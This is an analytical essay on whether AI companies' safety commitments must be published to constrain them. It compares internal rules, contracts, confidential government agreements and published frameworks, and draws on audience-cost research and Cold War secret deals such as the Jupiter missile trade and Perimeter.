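# Does an AI safety commitment need to be public to constrain behavior?

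## What counts as a commitment, and what it means for one to be public

AI safety commitments are promises that AI companies make about how they will limit the harm their models could do. The best-known ones are published on the companies' websites. Companies also make safety promises in internal rules, contracts and agreements with governments, which outsiders may never see. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. It therefore matters whether a voluntary promise changes what a company does, and whether it has to be public to do so.

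A simple safety commitment is a promise not to release a model that fails a particular test, such as one that measures whether the model would help a novice make a chemical weapon. A company can make this promise in at least four ways.

- As an internal rule. The chief executive signs a policy telling the release team to hold back any model that fails. Staff know about it, and nobody else needs to.
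- As a contract clause. The company promises a large customer or a cloud provider that it will not supply a model that has failed. The other party can sue if it does.
- As a confidential agreement with a government. Officials run test X before release, and the company agrees to wait for a pass. Both sides keep the terms to themselves.
- As part of a published framework. The company puts the sentence on its website, under its own name.

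Commitments with the same wording can differ in who could find out that a company broke them and what those people could do about it.

### Commitments, plans and binding

A commitment is a statement or arrangement that attaches harmful consequences to abandoning a later course of action. Those consequences might be damages, a fine, resignations, lost customers or embarrassment. A plan is what a company expects to do, and the company can drop it without such consequences. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, urges companies to explain their plans for various situations but keep those explanations separate from binding commitments.

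In practice, plans and commitments can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a list of dated safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In its main safety document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments," and promises to grade itself on them openly. In February 2026, it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method was to match everyone in its bug bounty program combined by January 1, 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of getting there. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on October 6. The goal was a plan with a small commitment attached, because Anthropic reserves the right to change the Roadmap and missing the date would probably have caused little more than some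 embarrassment.

A commitment binds a company if it makes the company act differently from how it would have acted without the commitment. This is hard to establish. If every model passes test X, the company has kept its word, but nobody has learned whether the commitment would have changed its behavior. If a model fails and the company holds it back, ordinary prudence or fear of a lawsuit might have led to the same decision. Even a genuine commitment can fail to bind, because the company may decide to break it and accept the consequences.

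OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows why it is difficult to tell whether a commitment has constrained a company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. On August 7, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, OpenAI's first. The framework may have caused the slowdown, but OpenAI also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform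 for sharing AI models. It might have paused for that reason alone, and an outsider cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Who has to hear the promise

The nearest audience for a commitment is the company's own staff and board, who carry out release decisions and can object, refuse or resign. An internal rule reaches them about as well as a published one. Anthropic promises three steps that don't need an outside reader: sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, letting staff report noncompliance anonymously, and updating its board on noncompliance reports every quarter.

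The state has stronger tools if some law or agreement gives it a reason to use them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, is one such law. Its central duty, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the nonprofit evaluator METR, is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework may therefore break the law as well. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and empowers government bodies to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have taken up similar schemes.

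Competitors matter because restraint is expensive for a company that exercises it alone. A rival that believes the promise about test X might adopt the same rule, or might see a chance to release first. Companies say openly that their own restraint depends on what others do. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. A promise to act if others do is a conditional pledge, and it can hardly influence rivals that never hear about it. AI Lab Watch recommends such pledges where a safety measure would be costly and ineffective for one company acting alone, and adds that the company should explain what assurance it would need from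 the others.

Most of the general public, meaning customers, voters, journalists and investors, cannot test a model or read an internal memo. They can still punish a company for breaking a promise if they learn of it.

### Three kinds of publicity

A commitment can be public in existence, in text or in compliance, meaning that outsiders know that it exists, what it says, or whether the company is keeping it. Almost any combination is possible, although people often call a commitment simply public or private. The table shows how public each of the four versions of the test X promise would usually be in each way.

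| Form | Who knows it exists | Who knows the text | Who knows whether the company complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | Staff | Staff | Staff and board |
| Contract clause | The parties, and others if they announce the deal | The parties, and a court if they end up in one | The other party, as far as the contract lets it check |
| Confidential agreement with a government | Company and officials, and the public if they announce it | Company and officials | Officials, as far as they can test |
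| Published framework | Everyone | Everyone | Mainly the company, unless it reports or lets a reviewer in |

A government and a company can announce a testing agreement but keep all its terms secret. The public then knows that a promise exists, but not whether a failed test would stop a release. Published frameworks tend to have the opposite problem, because anyone can read the promise but few can tell whether the company keeps it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied twelve published frameworks and found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. Seeing more of a company's conduct would not fully solve this, since a reader also needs to know what would count as a breach.

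Companies can also make their compliance partly public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a redacted account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. Under its policy, Anthropic must disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not of whether the resulting decisions were safe. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They would have an on-site working environment and agreed rules on publication. This gives a few more people access, but the public still depends on what they are able to publish.

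The public can read Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and its statement that the threshold has been met, but only part of the reasoning that connects them. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double its normal pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Much of the evidence is less accessible. METR had read an unredacted version of the relevant part of the August report, and thought that the public version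 understated the acceleration. By its calculation, the private figures implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of double. Even so, Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if they are not ready.

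In the primer's example, the "if" is a tripwire, a capability that triggers the duty. The capability is advising a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is two conditions. The company may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief could strip out the safeguards. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

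Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when such capabilities will arrive can agree to the same text. Someone who expects them never to arrive is agreeing to do little more than regular testing. But most of the burden comes later, when the company has a powerful model ready to sell and will most want to reinterpret the promise.

In its current policy, for example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections for certain models. These are models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges and are at least as robust as its first generation, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, continual searches for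 jailbreaks, and security measures. The specifics may change, but the company says the protections will not get weaker. It makes no such unconditional promise about the more demanding safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Since a February 2026 revision, it has said it cannot commit to following those on its own.

Even this fairly concrete promise leaves room for judgment about when it applies and which safeguards are enough. Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices with a model's help try to build and release a weapon, so companies use stand-ins such as questions on chemistry and biology. Someone then has to decide whether a good score means the model has crossed the threshold. For safeguards, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold, one step below Critical, until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends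 what that requires. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override that group.

In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, twenty had agreed to publish one under voluntary commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. By July 2026, five of the nine well-known developers that the Future of Life Institute graded had frameworks. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all already on METR's list. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had yet to publish a full one. Companies also keep revising their frameworks. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's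 policy since September 2023.

Some companies now publish a legal compliance framework in addition to their voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework covering the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and said that its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. It could matter a great deal which document contains a promise, because the state's power to enforce the voluntary one is less clear.

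### Three views

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what makes a company hold back a model that fails test X.

One view is that a commitment must be public to constrain behavior. People can't punish a company for breaking a promise they never heard of, and rivals can't match a restraint they don't know about. Publication also puts the company's leaders on record, so others can see if they back away from the commitment.

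Another view is that a private commitment can constrain a company, sometimes more than a public one. A customer with a right to sue, or an official who has the test results, may have more power over the company than members of the public who cannot check its claims. A company may also promise more, and in more detail, when competitors and potential attackers won't see the commitment.

On the third view, a company keeps a commitment only when the penalty for breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it would. Publicity matters only to the extent that it increases that penalty. A published promise that carries no penalty therefore constrains the company no more than a secret one.

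The dispute is about whether publicity makes a company keep its promise, whether it changes what competitors do, and whether anyone can check that the promise was kept. Those who want commitments to be public have to show that publicity has at least one of the first two effects, while defenders of private commitments don't need either. Checking is a problem for both sides, because a public audience cannot react to a breach it never detects, a contract partner cannot sue over one, and a regulator cannot fine a company for releasing a model that failed a test if only the company has seen the score.

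## The case that a commitment must be public

The argument for publishing AI safety promises draws on older work about bargaining and deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat, because the other side then has to take the offer or lose the deal. This works only if the other side knows about the commitment. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If a buyer and a seller there bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. Neither can then accept the other's offer, and the sale fails.

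The best-known illustration is Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. An American general who has never heard of the machine orders an attack a few days before the Soviet leader planned to announce the machine. The commitment is firm, but it deters nobody because the people it might have influenced don't know it exists.

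A company's promise not to release a model that fails test X may be meant to influence rivals, but it is also meant to constrain the company itself. Schelling's point applies to rivals, but it shows only that the company has to tell them about the promise, which it could do in a private letter, as governments do in secret diplomacy. Anyone who argues that the promise must be public needs to explain why a wider audience would make the company keep it.

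Schelling writes that pledging one's reputation is a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. Diplomats, for example, can make themselves unable to concede by arranging for critics at home to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession. A negotiator can use this device only if the audience knows the initial position and can observe the outcome. For an AI company, this means the public must be able to see both what the company promised and whether it complied, and publishing a framework shows only the promise.

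A large audience also helps because nobody can negotiate with it. Schelling considers a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can find the third party and bargain for the buyer's release, but if the buyer has made the same bet with many people, bargaining with all of them may be impractical. Similarly, a cloud provider with a contract clause about test X, or an official with a confidential agreement, could quietly agree to waive the test, whereas the company cannot get a waiver from everyone who has read the commitment on its website.

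Schelling also recommends wording a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgment, and attaching it to visible deeds rather than intentions, even if the deeds are unimportant in themselves. A government might punish people for carrying weapons, for example, because it can see that more easily than what they plan to do with them. The same reasoning suggests that a promise to publish test results a month before each release could constrain a company more than a promise to release only safe models. Safety is far more important than publishing on time, but outsiders can tell at once if the company hasn't published on time.

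### Audience costs

The political scientist James Fearon turned the idea of a pledged reputation into a formal model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, the leaders of two states in a crisis repeatedly choose whether to attack, escalate further or back down. Backing down in front of the public carries an audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation lasts. Bluffing therefore becomes riskier, and a leader who keeps escalating reveals something about how willing the state is to fight.

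Audience costs can also change what a leader wants to do. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that a leader who didn't originally think the issue worth a war may come to prefer fighting to the embarrassment of retreat. A safety commitment needs this second effect, because a company that would otherwise release the failed model will hold back only if the embarrassment of breaking its commitment outweighs the revenue.

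Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show they are serious. They tie their hands when they do something that will leave them worse off later if they don't follow through. They sink costs when they spend resources up front, for instance by mobilizing troops.

An AI company ties its hands when it publishes a promise not to release a model that fails test X. It gives up almost nothing by announcing the promise, and faces consequences only if it releases a model that has failed. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 was closer to a sunk cost. The company lost two weeks of training whatever it did afterwards, so an observer could take the pause as some evidence that it cared about the risk. But the loss gave OpenAI no extra reason to pause the next time. Constraining later decisions requires a commitment that ties the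 company's hands, and such a commitment is worth little unless somebody can notice a breach and act on it.

### Common knowledge

Punishing a company usually takes several people acting together. Publishing a commitment helps them do this because each can know that the others have seen it too, which private assurances often don't allow. Suppose a hundred researchers would resign if their company released a model that had failed a particular test, but each would do so only if most of the others did too. If the chief executive privately assured each of them that the company would respect the test, all hundred would know about the promise, but none would know that the others had heard it. After a breach, each might wonder whether anyone else felt cheated.

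If the company makes the promise on its website instead, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that the researchers know their colleagues have seen it and know their colleagues know the same about them. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone in the audience knows that others are watching. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms."

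If a company's own staff were the only audience for a commitment, announcing it at an all-hands meeting would work as well as posting it on a website. Publication is harder to replace when the people who would have to act together have never met, as with job applicants, customers and officials in different countries.

### Keeping, breaking and revising a promise

A simple model shows how much publicity could matter and where the argument is weakest. Its numbers are made up and could be in millions of dollars.

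Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that fails test X, and a model fails. Releasing it anyway would gain the company 100 but lose it 30 internally, through resignations and lost trust. If the promise is public, there is also a 0.5 chance that outsiders discover the breach, which would lose the company another 200. The expected loss is then 30 + (0.5 × 200) = 130, which is more than the gain of 100, so the company does better to keep its promise. If the promise is secret, outsiders can't tell that the release breaks it, so the loss is only 30 and the company releases the model.

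This changes if the company has a third option. Suppose it can announce that it has reconsidered test X, publish a new version of its framework without the test, and then release the model. Critics complain, and the company loses 60 in total.

| What the company does | Net gain if the promise is secret | Net gain if the promise is public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the promise | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 130 = −30 |
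| Revises it openly, then releases | Does not arise | 100 − 60 = 40 |

The company now rewrites the published promise. It never breaks its word, and the model that failed the test goes on sale anyway.

In this example, publishing the promise still doubles the temptation it can withstand, from 30 to 60, even though the company can revise it. If the company couldn't revise it, the limit would be 130. For the published promise to withstand a temptation worth 100, the company would have to lose more than 100 by revising it.

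The company's behavior also depends on the chance of exposure. If it can't revise the published promise, it keeps the promise only when that chance is above 0.35. If it can revise, no chance of exposure is high enough to make it keep the promise. It breaks the promise secretly when the chance is below 0.15 and revises it openly when the chance is above 0.15. Better monitoring would therefore turn a hidden breach into an open change of policy. This would help anyone trying to understand what the company is doing, but the company would still release the same model.

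In the model, the secret promise can never leak, which overstates the case for publicity. A disgruntled employee could reveal both the promise and the breach. If the company put the chance of that above 0.35, and the loss were still 200, it would keep the secret promise too.

### Do audiences punish broken promises?

The penalty for exposure is only an assumption in the model. Political scientists have tried to find out whether audiences really punish leaders for breaking their word, mostly by studying threats of war.

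Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, reported the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and back down. The evidence came from experiments embedded in public opinion surveys, in which respondents read about a hypothetical foreign crisis. In some versions the president stayed out of it, and in others the president threatened to use force and then backed down. The country did not fight in either case, so a difference in approval reflects the effect of the empty threat. Tomz found that the empty threat lowered approval across a wide range of conditions, and by more when the president had escalated further. People who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or general incompetence.

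A promise to hold back a model is a promise of restraint, which is rather different from a threat. The closest experiment, in *Backing Out or Backing In*, compared a president who abandons a threat with one who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Both lost support, but the president who broke the promise to stay out lost less. This mildly supports the view that a commitment must be public, since people seem to care about consistency even when the promise was to do nothing.

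Later work suggests that inconsistency explains only part of the measured audience cost. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences punish leaders both for inconsistency and for threatening force at all. Few people would object to a company promising to test its models, so the second penalty probably has no equivalent for AI companies. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a Duck of Minerva blog post by a researcher on another survey experiment, attributes a 28% drop in approval to respondents concluding that the leader was incompetent. The drop from inconsistency was far smaller. If that carries over to AI companies, one that can make its change of mind look competent may lose little approval.

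### The objections from history

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs arise often outside surveys. They note that a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. They searched international crises since 1945 for cases in which audience costs had shaped the outcome and found hardly any.

Snyder and Borghard explain this partly by arguing that leaders avoid clear threats. To keep some flexibility, leaders warn of unspecified consequences, and can later say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they had meant. The other main reason is that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which Snyder and Borghard considered the clearest case of an ultimatum, the threatening government backed down and its public did not punish it. They found no case in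 which a public that had opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Audience costs played a secondary role in a few crises, but in those the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

They also describe a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. AI companies usually have new information to point to. A company that wants to drop test X can say that the test is outdated or that the science has advanced, and it may well be right. The cost of open revision, set at 60 in the model, could therefore easily be 20.

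The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in a 2012 study of great-power crises. According to Slantchev's *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders prefer not to limit their own options, that opponents ignore it when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

Slantchev replies that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments that didn't constrain them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore commitments that did. He adds that Trachtenberg's own cases include governments trapped by their public commitments. During the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister Kiderlen stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats, and the government then suffered heavy political damage for accepting what the public saw as a humiliation. But Slantchev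 concedes that theorists have struggled to explain why audiences acting in their own interests would punish a leader for backing down.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the critics' doubts but think that case studies are a poor way to test the theory. A leader who makes a public statement to create audience costs is unlikely to write that down, because a public that learned of the plan would be less likely to impose those costs. Historians therefore can't infer much from the absence of such records. Statistical work offers some support for the theory. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs for individual countries from the history of their disputes, and found that higher costs work as a commitment device, encouraging a country to stand firm and its opponent to back down.

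Slantchev's argument applies quite well to AI companies. They hedge their frameworks and reserve the right to change them, and Anthropic states in its Roadmap that the goals are not hard commitments. Companies would seem to have little reason to add these caveats if breaking a published promise had no consequences. The caveats are therefore decent evidence that companies expect some consequences, although they may be thinking more of California's law than of public disapproval.

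The critics' point about substance seems stronger than their point about vagueness. Careful drafting can fix vague wording, but it can't make people angry about a broken promise if they like the result. As Snyder and Borghard note, the literature is also mostly about threats that leaders make during a crisis, rather than public commitments they made well in advance. Frontier safety frameworks are commitments made in advance, so the research applies to them less directly. By the time a framework applies, many of its first readers may have forgotten what it said.

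### Who could punish an AI company

AI Lab Watch applies a mild version of the view that commitments must be public to AI companies. It argues that when a company identifies a good action, the company should "also announce that it is doing so" and, where relevant, demonstrate it. Announcing good actions can draw attention to them, "make the lab more likely to do them", earn the company credit and help get other companies to follow. This implies that a company gives up some of the benefit of a good commitment by keeping it private, but not that a private commitment cannot bind.

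Whether announcing a promise makes a company more likely to keep it depends on who is listening. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. Gartzke and Lupu doubt that the public knows enough about foreign policy even with a free press. The public probably knows even less about the safeguards on a particular AI model, so a company's most important audiences are likely to be smaller groups that pay attention and have something the company wants.

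Recruits are a good candidate for an audience that would penalize a company for breaking a public commitment. AI companies compete for a limited number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. These researchers can read a company's published framework before they accept an offer and go elsewhere if the company has a record of breaking it. In Snyder and Borghard's few positive cases, the public likewise already wanted the policy its leader had promised.

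Existing staff can punish a company for breaking a promise whether or not the promise is public, and the model represents this as an internal penalty of 30. Publishing the promise might increase that penalty. Employees who object to a release can then point to a text that journalists and former colleagues have also read, and they may feel more embarrassed to work for a company that has publicly broken its promise.

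Customers are less likely to punish a breach, because a business that has been waiting for a better model gains from the release even if the model failed test X. The customer might leave if it took the breach as a sign that the company would also break promises about uptime or data protection, or if the model then caused harm. Investors also gain from an early release because they share in the revenue. They are likely to object mainly when a breach exposes the company to lawsuits, regulation or a scandal large enough to hurt the business.

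Legislators could impose the most serious consequence, because they can replace a voluntary promise with a legal duty for the whole industry. A few staff members can compare a published framework with what the company did, so millions of voters don't need to follow the details. A clear breach gives supporters of regulation a simple argument that voluntary promises have failed, but they can't cite a secret promise unless someone leaks it. An open revision is harder to use in this argument, because the company can tell legislators that it followed its own procedures and explained its reasons.

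## The case that a private commitment can bind

The public can punish a company for breaking its word, but so can a business partner, a board or a government, even if the promise was never published. Defenders of private commitments can therefore argue that a promise binds a company if somebody who knows about it has both the power and the will to enforce it. They can also argue that publishing a promise has drawbacks, which may leave it weaker than it would have been in private.

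Few people argue that a private commitment can bind an AI company. Most proposals ask for more disclosure, so the best evidence for secrecy comes from diplomacy. Secret agreements between governments have had a bad reputation since states misused them in the First World War, and the founders of the League of Nations and the United Nations tried to end them. Deeks (2016), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, finds that they are still common and that most of those that have come to light are consistent with the UN Charter, though governments may have hidden the worst ones more carefully.

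### A secret promise to an adversary

Rationalist theories of international relations treat private assurances as cheap talk, meaning that leaders can give and break them without penalty. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, explains how an enemy might still believe one. A leader who faces strong opposition at home and secretly reassures a foreign enemy gives that enemy damaging information, because the opposition would punish the leader if it found out. The enemy can release the information at any time, so a leader who didn't mean the reassurance would have little reason to take the risk. Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on Richard Nixon's assurances to China in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the 1993 Oslo Accord.

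This kind of promise still relies on possible public anger, but the public doesn't know about the promise yet, and the other party decides whether to reveal it.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States secretly promised the Soviet Union that it would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded this on October 27, 1962, in exchange for removing Soviet missiles from Cuba. President Kennedy's formal reply offered only a pledge not to invade Cuba. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters could also be removed. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, reproduced by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy said the withdrawal would take four to five months and the president could say nothing about it in public, because an announcement would tear NATO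 apart.

Nine men on the American side knew of the assurance, according to one of them, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy. They agreed to tell nobody else and to have Robert Kennedy warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of it would make it "null and void." Two days later Dobrynin brought Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the deal in writing. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts that Kennedy returned the letter the next day, saying such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career" if it ever surfaced.

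The United States kept the promise and removed the last Jupiter missile from Turkey on April 24, 1963 (National Security Archive, 2023), about a month later than Robert Kennedy had estimated. The Air Force leaders who organized the dismantling knew nothing of the deal, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the official in charge not to ask why he had been given the job. The full story emerged only in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

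Yarhi-Milo's theory fits the Jupiters fairly well, although they are not one of her cases. The Soviets could have hurt both Kennedys by revealing the trade. Robert Kennedy's refusal to leave a letter in circulation suggests that he took this risk seriously and wanted to give them less to reveal. The "null and void" condition kept the Soviets quiet, since talking early would have released the Americans from the deal. If the Americans had left the missiles in place, the Soviets would have had much less to lose by talking. They would also have had a good chance of finding out, because a missile base is hard to hide. The State Department advised against stopping people from photographing the trucks that took the missiles away, because it feared creating too much mystery.

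It is less clear that the promise changed what the United States did. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later wrote that the Jupiters were coming out anyway. But removing them took a lot of work. Turkey's military was reluctant, and Washington won it over with more military aid, early delivery of fighter-bombers and patrols by missile submarines. The promise probably affected the date of the withdrawal more than whether it happened.

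Keeping the trade secret also harmed others. President Kennedy lied to three former presidents and secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, as an appeaser for having suggested a trade. For more than 25 years, the official story was that American firmness had made Khrushchev back down. An AI company that delayed a model because of a secret promise would probably need a cover story too, and outsiders would draw the wrong lesson from the delay.

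### Binding yourself without telling anyone

At least one outside party, the Soviet government, knew about the Jupiter promise. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system may have restrained Soviet leaders even though no outsiders knew about it.

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a Russian system for launching a nuclear counterattack after an enemy has killed the country's leadership. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) pieced together how it works from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's instruments then detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, the station transmits a launch order to special rockets, which fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to the missiles.

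Accounts differ on how much of this is automated. Blair describes a small team carrying out a few mechanical procedures while machines do the rest. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, reports that the Soviets reconsidered a fully automatic design and built one that leaves the decision to three duty officers in an underground bunker. In the early 1990s, some former Soviet officials said that the automatic system never got past the idea or design stage.

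In an interview with Raz (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson gave three reasons why the Soviets kept the Perimeter system secret, even though doing so looks like the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviets were so secretive that they didn't even tell their own arms negotiators. The Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system if they had known about it. Thompson also argued that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. Leaders who saw incoming missiles on radar believed they had about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before they died, and the missiles might turn out to be a flock of geese. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because the counterattack would come even if they were dead.

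Raz doubted this, pointing out that the United States had publicized its Strategic Defense Initiative because it was a deterrent. The evidence for Thompson's third reason is rather weak. One of Perimeter's developers, Valery Yarynich, gave a similar account, but people who build a doomsday machine have an obvious motive to describe it as a safety device. Blair's article doesn't mention self-restraint. The best-known Soviet false alarm, in 1983, happened before Perimeter entered service in January 1985, so it can't show whether the system would have helped.

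If Thompson is right, though, secrecy removed all of Perimeter's value as a deterrent but none of its value as a restraint. Other countries could be deterred only if they were told what the Soviet Union would do, while Soviet leaders could be restrained as long as they knew about the system themselves.

Perimeter took away the main reason to launch early but attached no penalty to doing so, so strictly speaking it was not a commitment to wait. An AI company could do something similar by having a model ready to sell that has already passed its safety tests. Holding back a newer model that failed would then cost the company less, and no outsider would have to know about the plan.

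### Raising the cost of breaking a secret promise

A company can also raise the penalty for breaking a promise without reducing the temptation to break it. In the earlier example, a company broke its secret promise because releasing a model that had failed test X brought it a gain of 100 and an internal loss of only 30. Suppose it has also signed a confidential contract that requires it to pay a customer 90 if it releases such a model. It would now lose 120 by breaking the promise, 20 more than it would gain, so it holds the model back.

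A board veto could have the same effect. The chief executive might still be able to order the release, but the board could then fire the chief executive, and senior staff might leave during the fight. If these consequences together brought the cost to 120, the secret promise would hold.

A secret promise backed this way can be stronger than a published one. The company in the example could rewrite its public framework at a cost of 60, so it would abandon the published promise for any gain above 60. But it cannot rewrite a contract without the other party's agreement.

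The customer does have to notice the breach. If it notices with probability p, the expected cost is 30 + 90p, which exceeds 100 only when p is above about 0.78. The contract would therefore need to give the customer the test results or a right to inspect them. A board can notice a breach more easily if the company's rules require its approval before every release.

### Why a private threat can work better

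A promise can survive without publicity, and Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, gives a reason to think that publicity can do harm. In the standard model of audience costs, leaders have to threaten in public because a private threat doesn't commit them to following through. Kurizaki's model also gives the threatened leader a domestic audience. That leader looks weak at home after giving in to a public threat, but may escape notice if the threat was private. A private threat is less credible, but it can be just as effective because giving in to it does the leader less political damage.

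In an invented example, one government demands territory worth 30 to a second government, which would lose 80 in a war. If the demand is private, the second government does better to concede if it thinks the chance of war is above 30/80, or about 0.38. If the demand is public, conceding also brings a humiliation worth another 30, so the chance of war has to be above 60/80, or 0.75. Going public makes the threat more believable, but in this example the threat also has to be twice as believable to succeed.

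Kurizaki's example is the Alaska-Canada border dispute. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he was prepared to impose the American line by force, while a tribunal of jurists considered the question in public. The British member voted with the Americans, and Britain could present the result as a legal judgment.

Some evidence also suggests that governments take private messages seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963 to measure what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements had more influence than public ones, which were noisier, and actions had more influence than either. These findings are about what the White House believed, and a government can believe a promise that the other side later breaks.

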